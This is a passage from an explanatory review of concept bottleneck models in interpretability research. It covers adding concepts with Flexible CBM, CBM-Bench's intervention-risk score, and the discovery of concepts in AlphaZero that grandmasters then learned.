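A person who learns of a useful concept may want to add it to a trained model. In an ordinary CBM, the final layer has one weight for each pair of concept and class, so a new concept has no weights until someone retrains the layer. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (Du, Dou et al., 2025) replaces the fixed weights with a small network that takes CLIP's vector for a phrase such as "blue wings" and returns a weight for each class. The network can therefore handle phrases that were not in its training data.

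To keep explanations short, the method then subtracts the same threshold from all of a class's weights and sets negative results to zero. It picks the threshold so that the remaining weights add up to a learned total, τ. A smaller τ leaves fewer concepts. For example, if τ is 0.5 and three concepts have weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.5, which leaves weights of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.

Du and colleagues tested this by replacing the entire concept list, which GPT-3 had written, with one from a newer language model. They didn't retrain anything. These are the results with the larger of their two encoders:

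| Dataset | Original list | DeepSeek-V3's list | GPT-4o's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.2% | 94.9% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.6% | 62.3% | 59.7% |
| CUB | 80.5% | 23.1% | 28.7% |
| Places365 | 51.4% | 37.2% | 35.7% |
| ImageNet | 80.6% | 51.7% | 50.6% |

The model did well on ten everyday classes but lost most of its accuracy on birds. Some of the loss came from the new lists. For example, the model misclassified an indigo bunting, a bright blue bird, because DeepSeek-V3's list for birds didn't include "blue". Du and colleagues report that the model adapts to a new list after one more pass through the training data, and they advise caution with specialised subjects.

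Users would more often want to add one concept than replace a whole list, and adding one is much easier. The experiment replaced a whole list, so it provides little evidence about adding a single concept. It also used only phrases written by language models. The weights depend on the wording, so a discovered concept would need an accurate phrase before this method could use it.

### Estimating the risk of a correction

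Correcting a concept can make an answer worse if the score carries other information or the model detects the concept from the wrong part of an image. In CBM-Bench, Alshami and colleagues combine three such problems into an intervention-risk score:

risk = CTL + (1 − EPG) + (1 − purity)

CTL is the leakage score. EPG, the energy pointing game, is the share of a concept's heat map that falls inside the region where annotators marked the concept. Purity is a human concept's agreement with its best-matching model concept minus its agreement with the second-best, averaged over all human concepts. The risk runs from 0 to 3. A model with a CTL of 0.05, an EPG of 0.40 and a purity of 0.50 would have a risk of 0.05 + (1 − 0.40) + (1 − 0.50) = 1.15.

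Soft CBMs were generally more accurate than hard ones, most of all on PartImageNet, but had a higher risk.

Alshami and colleagues call the score a heuristic, and its value depends heavily on how researchers draw the heat maps. For an ordinary CBM on the CUB birds, EPG was 0.28 with one common method and 0.65 with another, so switching methods would change the risk by 0.37 even if the model stayed the same. The score also predicts problems from a model's other properties, without measuring what happens when someone makes a correction.

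Someone has to label a discovered concept before computing this score for it. CTL and purity require the concept's true value in each image, and EPG also requires its outline. M-CBM's automatic labels could approximate the true values, but they don't mark where in an image a concept appears. People who edit discovered concepts therefore have to test each edit on new data, as Rao and colleagues did.

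### Have discovered concepts taught people anything?

The best evidence that people can learn from a discovered concept comes from a study of the chess program AlphaZero, which is not a bottleneck model. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked inside it for concepts that human players lacked.

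AlphaZero compares many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers took the continuation it preferred and several worse ones, and recorded the network's internal vectors along each. They then searched for a concept vector that had a higher dot product with the internal vectors along the preferred continuation than along the worse ones, and that had as few nonzero entries as possible. For example, if a position in the preferred continuation has the vector (2, 1) and one in a worse continuation has (1, 3), the concept vector (1, 0) passes because its dot products are 2 and 1, while (0, 1) fails because its dot products are 1 and 3. For plans that avoid something, the dot product had to be lower along the preferred continuation.

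Two filters removed most of the uninteresting results:

- Teachability: another AI system had to get better at relevant positions after seeing examples of the concept.
- Novelty: the vector had to contain information that was present in AlphaZero's games but missing from games between people. The search covered two late layers of the network, where AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions than grandmasters' games did.

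In one position, most players would capture a pawn with a rook to continue an attack on the black king. AlphaZero instead withdrew its queen to start slowly regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board, which was the only way to keep its advantage. Schut and colleagues found concepts like the one behind this move hard to label without oversimplifying, so they taught the concepts through examples.

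Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in such positions, and then tried again. Schut and colleagues report that all four found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying, and describe the study as preliminary and small. Some of the improvement may come from getting used to AlphaZero's style rather than learning the concepts, and agreeing with AlphaZero on selected positions doesn't mean that the players would win more games. Still, the result suggests that a discovered concept can be useful to an expert even if nobody can name it.

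In another chess study, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human concepts, such as control of the centre, in a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected these concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but only 50–65% in its deeper layers. The deeper layers may hold concepts that people lack, or patterns that would make no sense to anyone.

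None of the bottleneck model studies described in earlier sections reports a comparable success, in which a discovered concept was new to specialists in medicine or science and later research confirmed it. BC-LLM came closest, with concepts that were new to a hospital's data science team but not necessarily to medicine. Du and colleagues mention newly discovered biomarkers as a reason to want flexible concept lists, but leave testing them to future work.

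Confirming a new concept is also harder in medicine than in chess, where a superhuman program can check a move. If a CBM found a new visual sign of melanoma, dermatologists would first have to learn to recognise it from examples and agree on which new images show it. Researchers would then have to test, in other patients with confirmed diagnoses, whether the sign predicts cancer better than the signs doctors already use.
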